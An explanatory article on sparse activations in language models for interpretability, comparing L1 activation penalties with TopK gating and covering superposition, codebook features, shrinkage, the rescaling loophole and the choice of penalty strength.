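# Sparse activations for interpretable neural networks: L1 penalties compared with TopK gating

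## Neurons, polysemanticity and the two ways to limit activity

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights, which are adjusted during training to improve the predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such a network's internal workings produce its outputs. According to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), the first step is to find the right components to analyse. Single neurons are a poor choice in most language models, because many of them are active on several unrelated kinds of text.

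One proposed remedy for polysemanticity is to let only a few neurons be active at once. Researchers mostly do this with either an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the training loss that grows with the total size of the activations, or a TopK gate, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the running sum of everything the components have output so far. Each layer adds to that sum twice, first through attention, which moves information between positions, and then through a feed-forward block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which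 works on each position separately. "Neuron" here means a hidden unit of the MLP unless otherwise stated.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, describe each neuron as a pair of vectors. Its key, kᵢ, is the input pattern that makes it activate; its value, vᵢ, is what it adds to the residual stream when it does. The neuron first measures how well the incoming vector x matches its key, by taking the dot product of the two. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. What remains is the neuron's activation, aᵢ, and the MLP's output is the sum of all the value vectors, each scaled by its activation:

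aᵢ = max(0, kᵢ · x)

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A neuron is active on an input when its activation is not zero. An inactive neuron adds nothing to the output, so an explanation of what the layer did on that input can leave it out. Sparse activity is appealing largely because it leaves fewer terms to interpret, such as eight instead of eight thousand.

ReLU produces exact zeros, but many newer models use smoother functions that do not. The Llama 3 models that Arora and colleagues study use SiLU, whose output is tiny for strongly negative inputs but almost never exactly zero. Practically every neuron in such a model is at least slightly active on every input, so counting the active ones requires choosing a cutoff or changing the network.

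### Why a polysemantic neuron is hard to read

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature of the input and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

An observer cannot tell from that neuron's activity which of the four kinds of text is present. The neuron's effect is no easier to interpret, since its value vector is fixed and it adds the same direction to the residual stream for a Korean sentence as for a citation. How that addition affects later layers depends on which other neurons are active, so the observer has to study them jointly, and there are soon too many combinations to examine. The weights become hard to interpret too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022)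 points out that a weight is typically intelligible only when it connects two things that are themselves intelligible. It also warns that many neurons seem to respond to a single thing if one inspects only the inputs that activate them most strongly, but respond to other things at lower levels of activation.

Arora and colleagues argue that ordinary neurons are a workable starting point for interpretability, contrary to a common view. In Llama 3.1 8B, on tests of subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The parents"), they found that about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, roughly as few units as the best rival method needed. Earlier work had done worse partly because it used the MLP's output vector instead of the activations inside the MLP. The result corrects the common view, but it only measures how many neurons matter for one task. Any of those 200 neurons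 may still serve unrelated functions on other text.

### Features and superposition

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as past tense or a character's name. The term is difficult to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. This definition suggests that polysemantic neurons appear when a network has too few neurons for the features it has to represent.

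If each feature had its own neuron, a network could not represent more features than it has neurons. But a feature can also correspond to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, yet the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap slightly, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature makes several others appear faintly active. Interference does little harm when features seldom occur together.

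"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect in a small network that had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

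If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, which makes those neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues call superposition one potential cause of polysemanticity because they found others. "Sparse" has two uses here. In the toy experiment, the *features* were sparse, meaning that each occurred rarely in the data, and this made superposition worthwhile. The remedy is to make the *activations* sparse, which is a property of the network, not of the data.

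### The quantities involved

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are exactly zero on a given input. The main model of Korznikov and colleagues has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which 8 can be active at once, giving an activation sparsity of 99.9%. Weight sparsity is the share of the network's weights that are zero. Neither implies the other. For example, a network can have very few connections and still have most of its neurons active on every input. Korznikov and colleagues treat weight sparsity as a separate approach to interpretability.

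L0 is the number of units active on an input, and L1 is the sum of their absolute activations. If four neurons have activations 3, 0, 0.5 and 0, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. Halving every activation lowers L1 to 1.75 but leaves L0 at 2. Interpretability researchers want a low L0 because it leaves them fewer units to examine. An L1 penalty penalizes L1 instead, and much of the argument over the method comes from that mismatch.

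Perplexity is the usual measure of a language model's capability. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood that the model assigns to the correct next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same test text with the same tokenization, and a small change in perplexity can accompany a larger change in performance on particular tasks.

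### The two constraints and their origins

An L1 penalty increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute activations, so a neuron stays active only where its activation lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty it adds. A TopK gate keeps the k largest activations in a layer for each input and sets the others to zero.

With an L1 penalty, the researcher chooses the penalty's strength and finds out afterwards how many neurons remain active, which can differ from one input to the next. A TopK gate lets the researcher set this number directly. With either method, researchers hope that neurons with few chances to be active will specialise.

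Both ideas are much older than large language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They trained a system to rebuild small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns, while minimising both the reconstruction error and a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. The learned patterns were localised and oriented, much like the edges that the cortical cells respond to. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of the penalty, including the absolute value, which is an L1 penalty, and got similar results from all three. They also remarked that making activity sparse made the units respond more selectively, which is the effect interpretability researchers want.

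In the 2000s, machine learning researchers applied the idea to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer. A hidden layer larger than the input can copy it and learn nothing, so researchers added penalties to prevent that. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, review a range of these penalties. Some penalised the hidden units' bias terms, others penalised the outputs themselves, and several pushed each unit's average output towards a small target such as 0.05. They thought L1 seemed the most natural choice, but few papers on sparse autoencoders had used it, and nobody had compared the variants properly.

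TopK gating developed separately, from winner-take-all networks, which pick out the largest of a set of numbers. *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988) traced these networks back to work by Grossberg in 1973 and generalised them to pick out the K largest. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) put this kind of selection inside an autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey objected that some existing penalties made each unit rarely active *across the dataset* without guaranteeing that any given input had a sparse representation. Their network computed all its hidden activations, kept the k largest, zeroed the others and sent the training signal back only through those it kept. They judged it by how well its features served to classify images of handwritten digits and toys, not by whether a person could understand the units. They also found a problem that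 the method still has. When k was low, such as 15 on the digits, training reinforced the few units selected early and never adjusted some of the others. They called those units dead, and dealt with them by starting at k = 100 and lowering it gradually over the first half of training.

### Three places to apply a constraint

Either constraint can act on the MLP neurons of the language model itself. Korznikov and colleagues do this with a gate, in a five-layer transformer they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Since only 8 neurons per layer can be active, they made the MLP layers 32 times as wide as the residual stream.

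A second option is to constrain the hidden state that one layer passes to the next. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) built transformers in which every layer except the last two keeps only the 64 largest of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 entries. They call the entries neurons. Elhage and colleagues reserve that word for units that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a function like ReLU to each one separately. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no such units, because one could rotate its axes and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing what the model computes. A TopK gate on the hidden state selects individual entries, which removes that freedom and makes the word defensible. These neurons still differ from MLP neurons, and a finding about one kind may not carry over to the other.

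The third place is outside the model, in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a larger set of hidden units, called latents, only a few of which are active. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of one direction per active latent. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512-neuron layer and used an L1 penalty to keep the latents sparse. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes the TopK version, which rebuilds each vector from a fixed number of its most active latents. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

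Constraining the neurons or the hidden state changes the model, whereas an autoencoder only describes one. Elhage and colleagues listed both strategies for dealing with superposition, which were to build models without it or to find the hidden directions in models that have it, and they also allowed for hybrids. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes improving a probe of a fixed model from making the model itself more interpretable.

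Each strategy has a drawback. Takahashi and colleagues note that if an autoencoder has no latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers can't tell whether the autoencoder missed the concept or the model never represented it distinctly. Building the constraint into the model avoids this ambiguity, but it helps researchers understand only the new model and doesn't explain the dense models already in use.

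"Capability cost" also means two different things. When the constraint is part of the model, the term refers to worse prediction, which affects everyone who uses the model. In the 24-layer models of Takahashi and colleagues, the gate raised perplexity on held-out text from 11.76 to 14.96 at the smaller width and from 9.33 to 11.63 at the larger. An autoencoder leaves the language model's own predictions unchanged, so the term refers instead to reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Researchers often measure this error by running the language model on the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones and recording how much the loss rises, but the increase still measures how much the autoencoder leaves out.

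Most direct comparisons between L1 and TopK come from autoencoders. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), for example, uses TopK autoencoders because earlier work had found them easier to train and better at reconstruction than ReLU-based ones. Those are good reasons to use TopK for describing a finished model, but they do not show which constraint would do less damage to a language model trained under it.

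## The case that limiting active neurons makes them specialise

Supporters of limiting active neurons expect the limit to change what neurons learn, because neurons must compete to be among the few that stay active. *Training for Interpretability*, a self-published essay about experiments on a small transformer, argues that a neuron that responds weakly to many contexts is unlikely to survive the cutoff, so the model does better with neurons that respond strongly to narrow contexts. Without this change, the limit would silence most of a layer but leave each neuron as polysemantic as before, which would do little for interpretability.

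Neurons "compete" under a TopK gate in the sense that the gate ranks them by activation and keeps only the highest. Suppose a gate keeps one neuron per input. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on recipes, weather reports and football scores. Neurons B, C and D each have an activation of 3 on one of those kinds of text and 0 on the other two. The gate keeps B on recipes, C on weather reports and D on football scores, and sets A to zero each time. A plain ReLU layer would have added A's contribution to the output in all three cases.

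Training then widens the difference. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, meaning the direction in which a small change to the output raises the loss fastest, and let η be the size of a training step. For a neuron that the gate keeps, one step of ordinary gradient descent changes the key and the value vector by

Δkᵢ = −η (g · vᵢ) x

Δvᵢ = −η aᵢ g

Both changes are zero for a neuron that the gate sets to zero. If more of B's value vector would have improved the prediction on a recipe, then g · v is negative for B and its key moves towards x, so B responds more strongly to similar recipes. B's value vector also shifts to improve predictions on recipes. A's weights don't change. Over many steps, each neuron's weights come to reflect the inputs on which the gate kept it.

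Inactive neurons also receive no updates in a plain ReLU layer, but a neuron there needs only a positive match with the input to be active. With TopK gating, its match must be among the K best in the layer. An L1 penalty pushes activations towards zero more mildly and doesn't rank them, so a neuron's weak activations can survive.

Supporters of this idea differ in how much they claim. Korznikov and colleagues write that with a wide layer and a small K "each neuron must specialise", though the same sentence calls sparsity an inductive bias, which is a tendency and not a guarantee. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) say that a lower k forces neurons to specialise further, while a higher k lets each one react more generally.

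One could instead try to make neurons specialise by making them independent of each other. *Training for Interpretability* tests this on a transformer with about 30 million parameters. A penalty on correlated activations cut the correlation between neurons by about 40%, but polysemanticity rose by about 15%. The author measured polysemanticity by how evenly a neuron's activity spread over categories of context. The essay's explanation is that a neuron for mammals and verbs can be independent of a neuron for birds and adjectives while both remain polysemantic. The author concludes that training has to act on each neuron's own selectivity, which competition does.

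That explanation also shows a gap in the competition argument. Competition removes neurons that respond weakly to many contexts, but not neurons that respond strongly to several. A neuron with an activation of 3 on both recipes and tax law would stay active on both, because the ranking doesn't penalise it for combining them. The argument rules out such neurons only if we also assume that each neuron gets too few chances to fire to serve several purposes.

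### Active neurons per input and firing rate per neuron

L0 is the number of neurons that fire on an input, and a neuron's firing rate is the share of inputs on which it fires. People often call a network "sparse" without saying which they mean. A TopK gate directly sets only L0, which it caps at K.

The number of neurons that fire on each token determines how often the average neuron fires. If K of N neurons fire on each of T tokens, there are K × T activations in total, or K × T / N per neuron on average. Dividing by T gives an average firing rate of K/N. The rate is slightly lower if fewer than K neurons have positive activations on some inputs. The same calculation works for an L1 penalty, with the average L0 in place of K.

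| Model | Active per input (K) | Neurons (N) | Average firing rate | Firings per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 8 | 256 | 3.1% | 31,250 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 64 | 8,192 | 0.8% | 7,813 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 8 | 8,192 | 0.1% | 977 |
| Takahashi and colleagues | 64 | 1,024 | 6.3% | 62,500 |
| Takahashi and colleagues | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% | 31,250 |

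A layer with 8 of 256 neurons active and one with 64 of 2,048 active have the same average firing rate, but the second has eight times as many active neurons to examine on each input. Two layers can also both have 8 active neurons while the typical neuron in one fires 32 times as often as in the other. If specialisation depends on how rarely a neuron fires, then assessing it requires the layer's width as well as the number of active neurons.

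K/N sets only the average firing rate, so individual neurons can fire more or less often. In a layer where 8 of 8,192 neurons are active on each token, one neuron could fire on every token while the other 8,191 shared the remaining seven places, and the average would still be about 0.1%. A low firing rate also doesn't establish that a neuron has one meaning. A neuron that fires on 977 of a million tokens could respond to recipes, tax law and Korean. Conversely, a neuron that responds only to the word "the" would fire far more often than average and still be monosemantic.

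### Rare features and rarely active neurons

The experiments in "Toy Models of Superposition" seem at first to contradict this approach, because neurons became *more* polysemantic as features became sparser. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron served a single feature when every feature was always present, and also when each feature was present 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic.

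The reason is easiest to see with two features and one hidden dimension. The network can drop one feature or store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. If it stores both, a ReLU at the output turns negative values into zero, so when only one feature is present, the output for the other is correctly zero. The two cancel only when they occur together. If each is present independently on a share p of inputs, both are present on p² of them, while the benefit of storing the second feature is proportional to p. As features become rarer, interference therefore falls faster than the benefit. Both features are present on a quarter of inputs at p = 0.5, and on one in ten thousand at p = 0.01.

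But the sparsity in these experiments belonged to the data, and Elhage and colleagues placed no limit on how many neurons could be active. (The data are not the only influence. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports toy models with 1,000 features in which weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, also changed the degree of superposition.)

A neuron that responds to ten features, each present on 0.1% of tokens and seldom together, fires on about 1% of tokens, or about ten times as often as any one of those features occurs. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as exploiting this gap between the sparsity of neurons and the sparsity of features. A limit that lowers the neuron's firing rate to 0.1% closes the gap by leaving room for only one such feature.

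Based on the arithmetic, I think this is the best version of the argument, at least for features of about that frequency, but it also shows where the limit no longer has an effect.

Elhage and colleagues guess that their own names occur in well under one token in a million. A neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens could respond to a thousand features that rare.

### Why the layers are wide

Elhage and colleagues found that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations easily removed superposition from their toy models but raised the loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain level of importance. Removing superposition from a layer of fixed size therefore means losing some features.

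Adding neurons relieves both pressures, because it lowers K/N and provides neurons to represent the displaced features. Supporters therefore recommend a large N with a small K, as in the main model of Korznikov and colleagues.

Elhage and colleagues also argue that the real constraint is computation rather than the number of neurons, which makes superposition less efficient than it looks. If only active neurons used any computation, ten dedicated neurons that each fired on 0.1% of tokens would use no more than one shared neuron that fired on 1%, and they would not interfere with each other. They concede that this accounting is probably too optimistic. An ordinary TopK gate saves far less computation than this, because the layer has to compute every neuron's activation before the gate can rank them. Mixture-of-experts models come closer by grouping neurons into blocks and running only a few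 blocks on each input.

The extra width needed to offset a lower limit on active neurons may be moderate. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits (K) and fitted a formula to their losses. The formula predicts that cutting K from 64 to 8 would leave the loss unchanged if the layer were about 2.3 times as wide, and the average firing rate would fall about 18-fold. Takahashi and colleagues kept K at 64 and found that the entries of their wider hidden state responded to a narrower range of tokens, as the argument predicts.

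Extra neurons help only if training uses them, though. When Korznikov and colleagues doubled the width from 8,192 to 16,384 neurons at K = 8, the share of dead neurons rose from 3.5% to 22.9%, so the average firing rate among the neurons still in use fell only from about 0.10% to 0.06%, instead of halving.

### Codebook Features, an early attempt

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built a limit of this kind into transformers before most of the work described above. They inserted a "codebook", typically a library of 10,000 learned vectors called codes, after a model's attention heads, its MLP layers or both. At each position, the codebook finds the k codes most similar to the activation vector and replaces the vector with their sum. Each code is either on or off, so no information can pass through faint activations. Eight codes out of 10,000 can carry 91 bits, compared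 with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to models and trained the whole network to predict text through them. In their clearest test, a four-layer transformer had to track the state of a 100-state machine from the strings of digits it generated. Each MLP layer had 128 neurons and one active code. Some codes fired on a particular state, others on one of the 686 combinations of a state and the digit that followed it. The state codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neurons at the same recall. Replacing a state's codes in the MLP layers with those of another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state, so the codes causally affected its predictions. However, the restriction reduced valid transitions in the model's output from 96.8% to 63.7%, and recovering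 nearly all of that loss took 128 active codes.

In a 410-million-parameter language model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months, for names beginning with B and for topics such as football. With eight codes active per attention head, the loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Codes detected simple patterns in text better than neurons did, but Tamkin and colleagues had chosen the patterns to suit codes that already looked interpretable, which they acknowledge may favour the codes. Ferrao and colleagues object that the evidence for interpretability was mostly qualitative and that codebooks slow the model down. Their own method applies the limit during training and removes it afterwards. They report more specialised neurons even though total activation increased.

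In the codebooks, too, K/N only loosely constrains how often individual units fire. In a one-layer model of children's stories, a few codes fired extremely often and many almost never fired. In the state-tracking model, one of 10,000 codes was active for each token, an average rate of 0.01% per code. But the first MLP layer used only 11 codes, so each of those fired on about 9% of tokens on average. These codes were still easy to interpret because they corresponded to individual digits.

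Later layers had the reverse problem. Their codes fired less often, but more of them covered several states. A shortage of codes probably doesn't explain this, since the last MLP layer used 247 of its 10,000, unless training was unable to bring the others into use. The merged states tended to lead to similar predictions, and Tamkin and colleagues suspect that by this depth the network had moved from identifying the state to predicting the next token. Such a code could be called monosemantic with respect to what it predicts, even though it is polysemantic with respect to the input. That description would not fit the case Bricken and colleagues constructed, in which the standard language-modelling loss favours a neuron that serves two features with *different* predictions.

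## The case for a soft L1 penalty

An L1 penalty limits activity by changing what training minimises. The loss on each input becomes

loss = task loss + λ (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_N|)

In a language model, the task loss is the error in predicting the next token. In a sparse autoencoder, it is the squared distance between the original activation vector and the rebuilt one. The coefficient λ sets how much each unit of activation adds to the total loss. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and if λ is large enough, every activation in the layer becomes zero.

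The penalty also changes how a neuron learns. In the notation of the previous section, the update to the key of a neuron that is active on input x becomes

Δkᵢ = −η (g · vᵢ + λ) x

The extra λ pushes the key away from every input x that activates the neuron, so the key moves towards x only if more activation would lower the task loss by more than λ per unit of activation.

### Why the penalty uses L1 instead of L0

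Researchers want few active neurons, but the number of active neurons, L0, is hard to penalize directly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that L0 is not differentiable. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 and one with an activation of 100 each add 1 to the count, and a small change to either leaves the count unchanged. The gradient of L0 is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent gets no information about which way to move. Bricken and colleagues point out that finding the smallest set of active units exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general, so practical methods either search greedily or solve a relaxed version, such as one that replaces L0 with L1.

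Many other penalties are differentiable, but most don't produce zeros. The slope of L1 is λ for any positive activation, however small. The slope of a squared penalty, λa², is 2λa, so its pressure fades as the activation approaches zero, just when it is needed. The squared penalty also favours spreading activity across neurons, because one neuron at 3 incurs a penalty of 9λ, while two at 1.5 incur a total of 4.5λ. Under L1, the penalty is 3λ in both cases. Bengio and colleagues describe the Student-t penalty, log(1 + a²), as closely related to L1, but its slope also vanishes at zero.

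### The one-neuron case

The effect of that constant slope is easiest to see with a single unit. Let x be the activation that would serve the task perfectly, and let f be the activation that training settles on. With a squared-error task loss, training minimises

(x − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0

The derivative with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ. Setting it to zero gives f = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, this value is negative and therefore not allowed. The derivative is then positive for every f ≥ 0, so the loss is lowest at f = 0. Both cases fit in one formula:

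f = max(0, x − λ/2)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the effect of an L1 penalty with x = 1 and λ = 1, where the best activation is 1/2. An activation of 1 reproduces x exactly but incurs a penalty of 1, while an activation of 0 has no penalty but a squared error of 1. An activation of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 and a penalty of 1/2, for a total loss of 3/4.

| Activation that serves the task (x) | Activation after training (f), λ = 1 | Share lost |
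|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It subtracts λ/2 from every activation and sets any negative result to zero. The same subtraction produces both the exact zeros and the shrinkage, so no choice of λ gives one without the other. Setting activations of up to 0.5 to zero also reduces every stronger activation by 0.5. In this example, an L0 penalty would keep x unchanged whenever x² exceeded λ and otherwise set it to zero, so the surviving activations would not shrink.

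*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, an essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, derives the same rule for a feature that is present on only some inputs. The rule does not depend on how often the feature occurs, so in this simple case the penalty suppresses features for being weak, not for being rare. The essay compares the effect to the Lasso, a regression method that puts an L1 penalty on its coefficients. Its full name, "Least Absolute Shrinkage and Selection Operator", describes both halves of the rule.

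The formula assumes that the unit interferes little with others and that the task loss is a squared error. Neither assumption holds exactly in a language model, but the condition behind the formula still applies. An active neuron settles where slightly more activation would lower the task loss by exactly λ per unit of activation, and a neuron stays at zero if a small initial activation would lower the loss by less than λ per unit. An active neuron therefore settles below the activation that minimizes the task loss, because at that minimum slightly more activation would not lower the loss.

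Shrinkage is the most common complaint against L1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call L1 an imperfect approximation of L0 and list shrinkage among their reasons for using TopK. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that re-fitting the activation strengths closed 91% of an L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that an encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are. The penalty helps with detection but harms estimation, so one reply to the complaint is to apply it only to detection.

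### What the penalty has going for it

An L1 penalty is easy to add. It gives every active neuron a gradient, so an ordinary optimiser can gradually lower an unhelpful activation to zero, whereas a TopK gate switches neurons on and off abruptly as their ranks change. The penalty also applies only during training, so the final model is an ordinary ReLU network. A TopK gate remains part of the model and must still run at inference.

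Adding an L1 penalty can require few changes to training. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to two billion parameters with an L1 penalty on the MLP activations, to make them faster rather than easier to interpret. They used ReLU instead of the smoother functions common in recent models, added the penalty to the loss, and kept the other training settings of their unpenalised models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each MLP layer were active on each token. With the coefficient they recommend, the average fell to 29, with little loss in performance.

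The more interesting argument for L1 is that it lets the number of active neurons vary from token to token. When a prediction requires many neurons, each can reduce the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty. When the next token is obvious, few will. Cetin and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they counted active neurons over about a million tokens. The counts were lowest on fragments of web links, such as "doi" and "nih", and on the first parts of contractions, such as "doesn", where the next token is easy to guess. They were highest on words that carry a lot of information about a passage, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". The first tokens of a sequence, where the model has almost no context, also activated far more neurons than later ones.

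Activity also varied by layer, with the first two layers the least active and the average peaking in the first half of the network. Setting K = 29 everywhere would have allowed as many neurons for "doesn" as for "formaldehyde", and as many in the first layer as in the most active one.

This flexibility can both help and hurt interpretability. The largest number of active neurons on a single token was often more than ten times the layer's average, so an explanation that is short on most tokens can be very long on some. Even under the heaviest penalty Cetin and colleagues tried, which left less than one neuron active on average, a small share of tokens activated several hundred. They did not compare their model with one that had the same average but a fixed limit. The pattern is consistent with harder tokens getting more neurons, but it doesn't establish how much the extra neurons improve the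 predictions.

### The rescaling loophole

A network can lower an L1 penalty without becoming sparser. For example, a ReLU neuron with an activation of 4 and a value vector v adds 4v to the output. If training halves the neuron's key and doubles its value vector, the activation falls to 2, but the neuron still adds 2 × 2v = 4v. The network computes the same function and the neuron is active on exactly the same inputs, but its share of the penalty has halved. Nothing in the L1 penalty prevents training from repeating this until the penalty is negligible.

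The problem was known well before anyone trained autoencoders on language models. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) calls it a scale ambiguity and avoids it by normalising each decoder vector to length 1. Bricken and colleagues did the same. With the length fixed, halving an activation also halves its contribution to the reconstruction, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty just by rescaling.

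Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, describes another solution. The team stopped fixing the lengths and multiplied each activation by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty:

penalty = λ (|f₁| ‖d₁‖ + |f₂| ‖d₂‖ + …)

The L1 penalty now weights each latent's activation, fᵢ, by the norm of its decoder vector, dᵢ, so halving fᵢ and doubling dᵢ leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic's interpretability team thought this was the most important improvement to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

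Cetin and colleagues did neither in their language models. Their penalty counts only the activations, not the value vectors. But they trained with weight decay, which limits the loophole by penalizing large value vectors. If a key and a value vector both have length 1, their squared lengths add up to 2. Halving the key and doubling the value raises the total to 4.25, and doing so again raises it to about 16. Each round only halves the activation penalty, so eventually the increase in the weight decay term exceeds the reduction in the activation penalty.

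Weight decay doesn't fully prevent this rescaling. How much still happens depends on the strength of the decay, on λ and on how active the neuron is, so the same λ can put different pressure on different neurons. The penalty still worked for Cetin and colleagues, reducing the number of active neurons from 911 to 29. But rescaling makes a falling L1 poor evidence of growing sparsity, so anyone who uses the penalty in a language model should count the active neurons directly.

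The loophole may even help a little with shrinkage, because a language model can make up for activations that are too small by lengthening its value vectors. An autoencoder whose decoder vectors have a fixed length can't do this. Lengthening the value vector could restore the full contribution of a neuron that always fires at the same strength. It only partly corrects a neuron whose strength varies, because soft thresholding subtracts a constant from each activation, while a longer value vector multiplies each contribution by the same factor. If activations of 1 and 3 have shrunk to 0.5 and 2.5, the value vector would need to be doubled in the first case and lengthened by a fifth in the second.

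### Exact zeros need the right activation function

The soft-threshold formula, max(0, x − λ/2), is a ReLU with λ/2 subtracted from its input, a connection *Saturating Auto-Encoders* also makes. A ReLU neuron can therefore compute the formula exactly. When the neuron's input is negative, its activation is zero, it incurs no L1 penalty, and it stays at zero under small changes to the input. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) had already stressed that such units create representations with "true zeros".

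GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, has no such flat region. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which is always positive, so the output is zero only at z = 0. For large positive z that probability is close to 1, and GELU behaves much like ReLU. As z decreases from 0, the output falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75, then rises towards zero, reaching about −0.004 at z = −3 and about −0.000001 at z = −5.

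An L1 penalty on a GELU neuron pushes its activation towards zero, whether the activation is positive or negative. If the neuron's input z is below −0.75, the penalty drives z further down, and the activation shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If z is above −0.75, the penalty pushes it towards 0, where the activation is zero. But z varies with the text, so it is exactly 0 only by coincidence. The penalty therefore makes many activations tiny, but L0 stays at the full width of the layer.

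The same goes for SiLU. When Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU and no penalty, all 5,632 neurons in a layer were non-zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models with SiLU or GELU can still be sparse in effect because many of their activations are small, though these still contribute to the output.

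An L1 penalty requires no change of architecture only if the model already uses ReLU. For most current models, the researcher has to replace the activation function first, which means training a new model or retraining an existing one. Cetin and colleagues' unpenalised models averaged 47.1% on a set of reasoning tasks with SiLU and 46.4% with ReLU, so the replacement seems to reduce performance only slightly.

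### Choosing λ

λ sets the number of active units only indirectly, so a researcher who wants about 30 has to find the right λ by trial and error. Anthropic's notes show how far the result can vary. The team trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on three sets of activations from small language models, after rescaling the data so that a given λ would mean the same thing across models of different sizes.

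| λ | One-layer model, MLP | Four-layer model, MLP | Four-layer model, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 264 | 82 |
| 5 | 39 | 70 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 9 |

The entries are the average numbers of active latents (L0). At λ = 2 the largest is more than three times the smallest. Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the count to a fifth in the first column and to a tenth in the second, so multiplying λ by a constant wouldn't correct for the difference. L0 was also unstable between training runs. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

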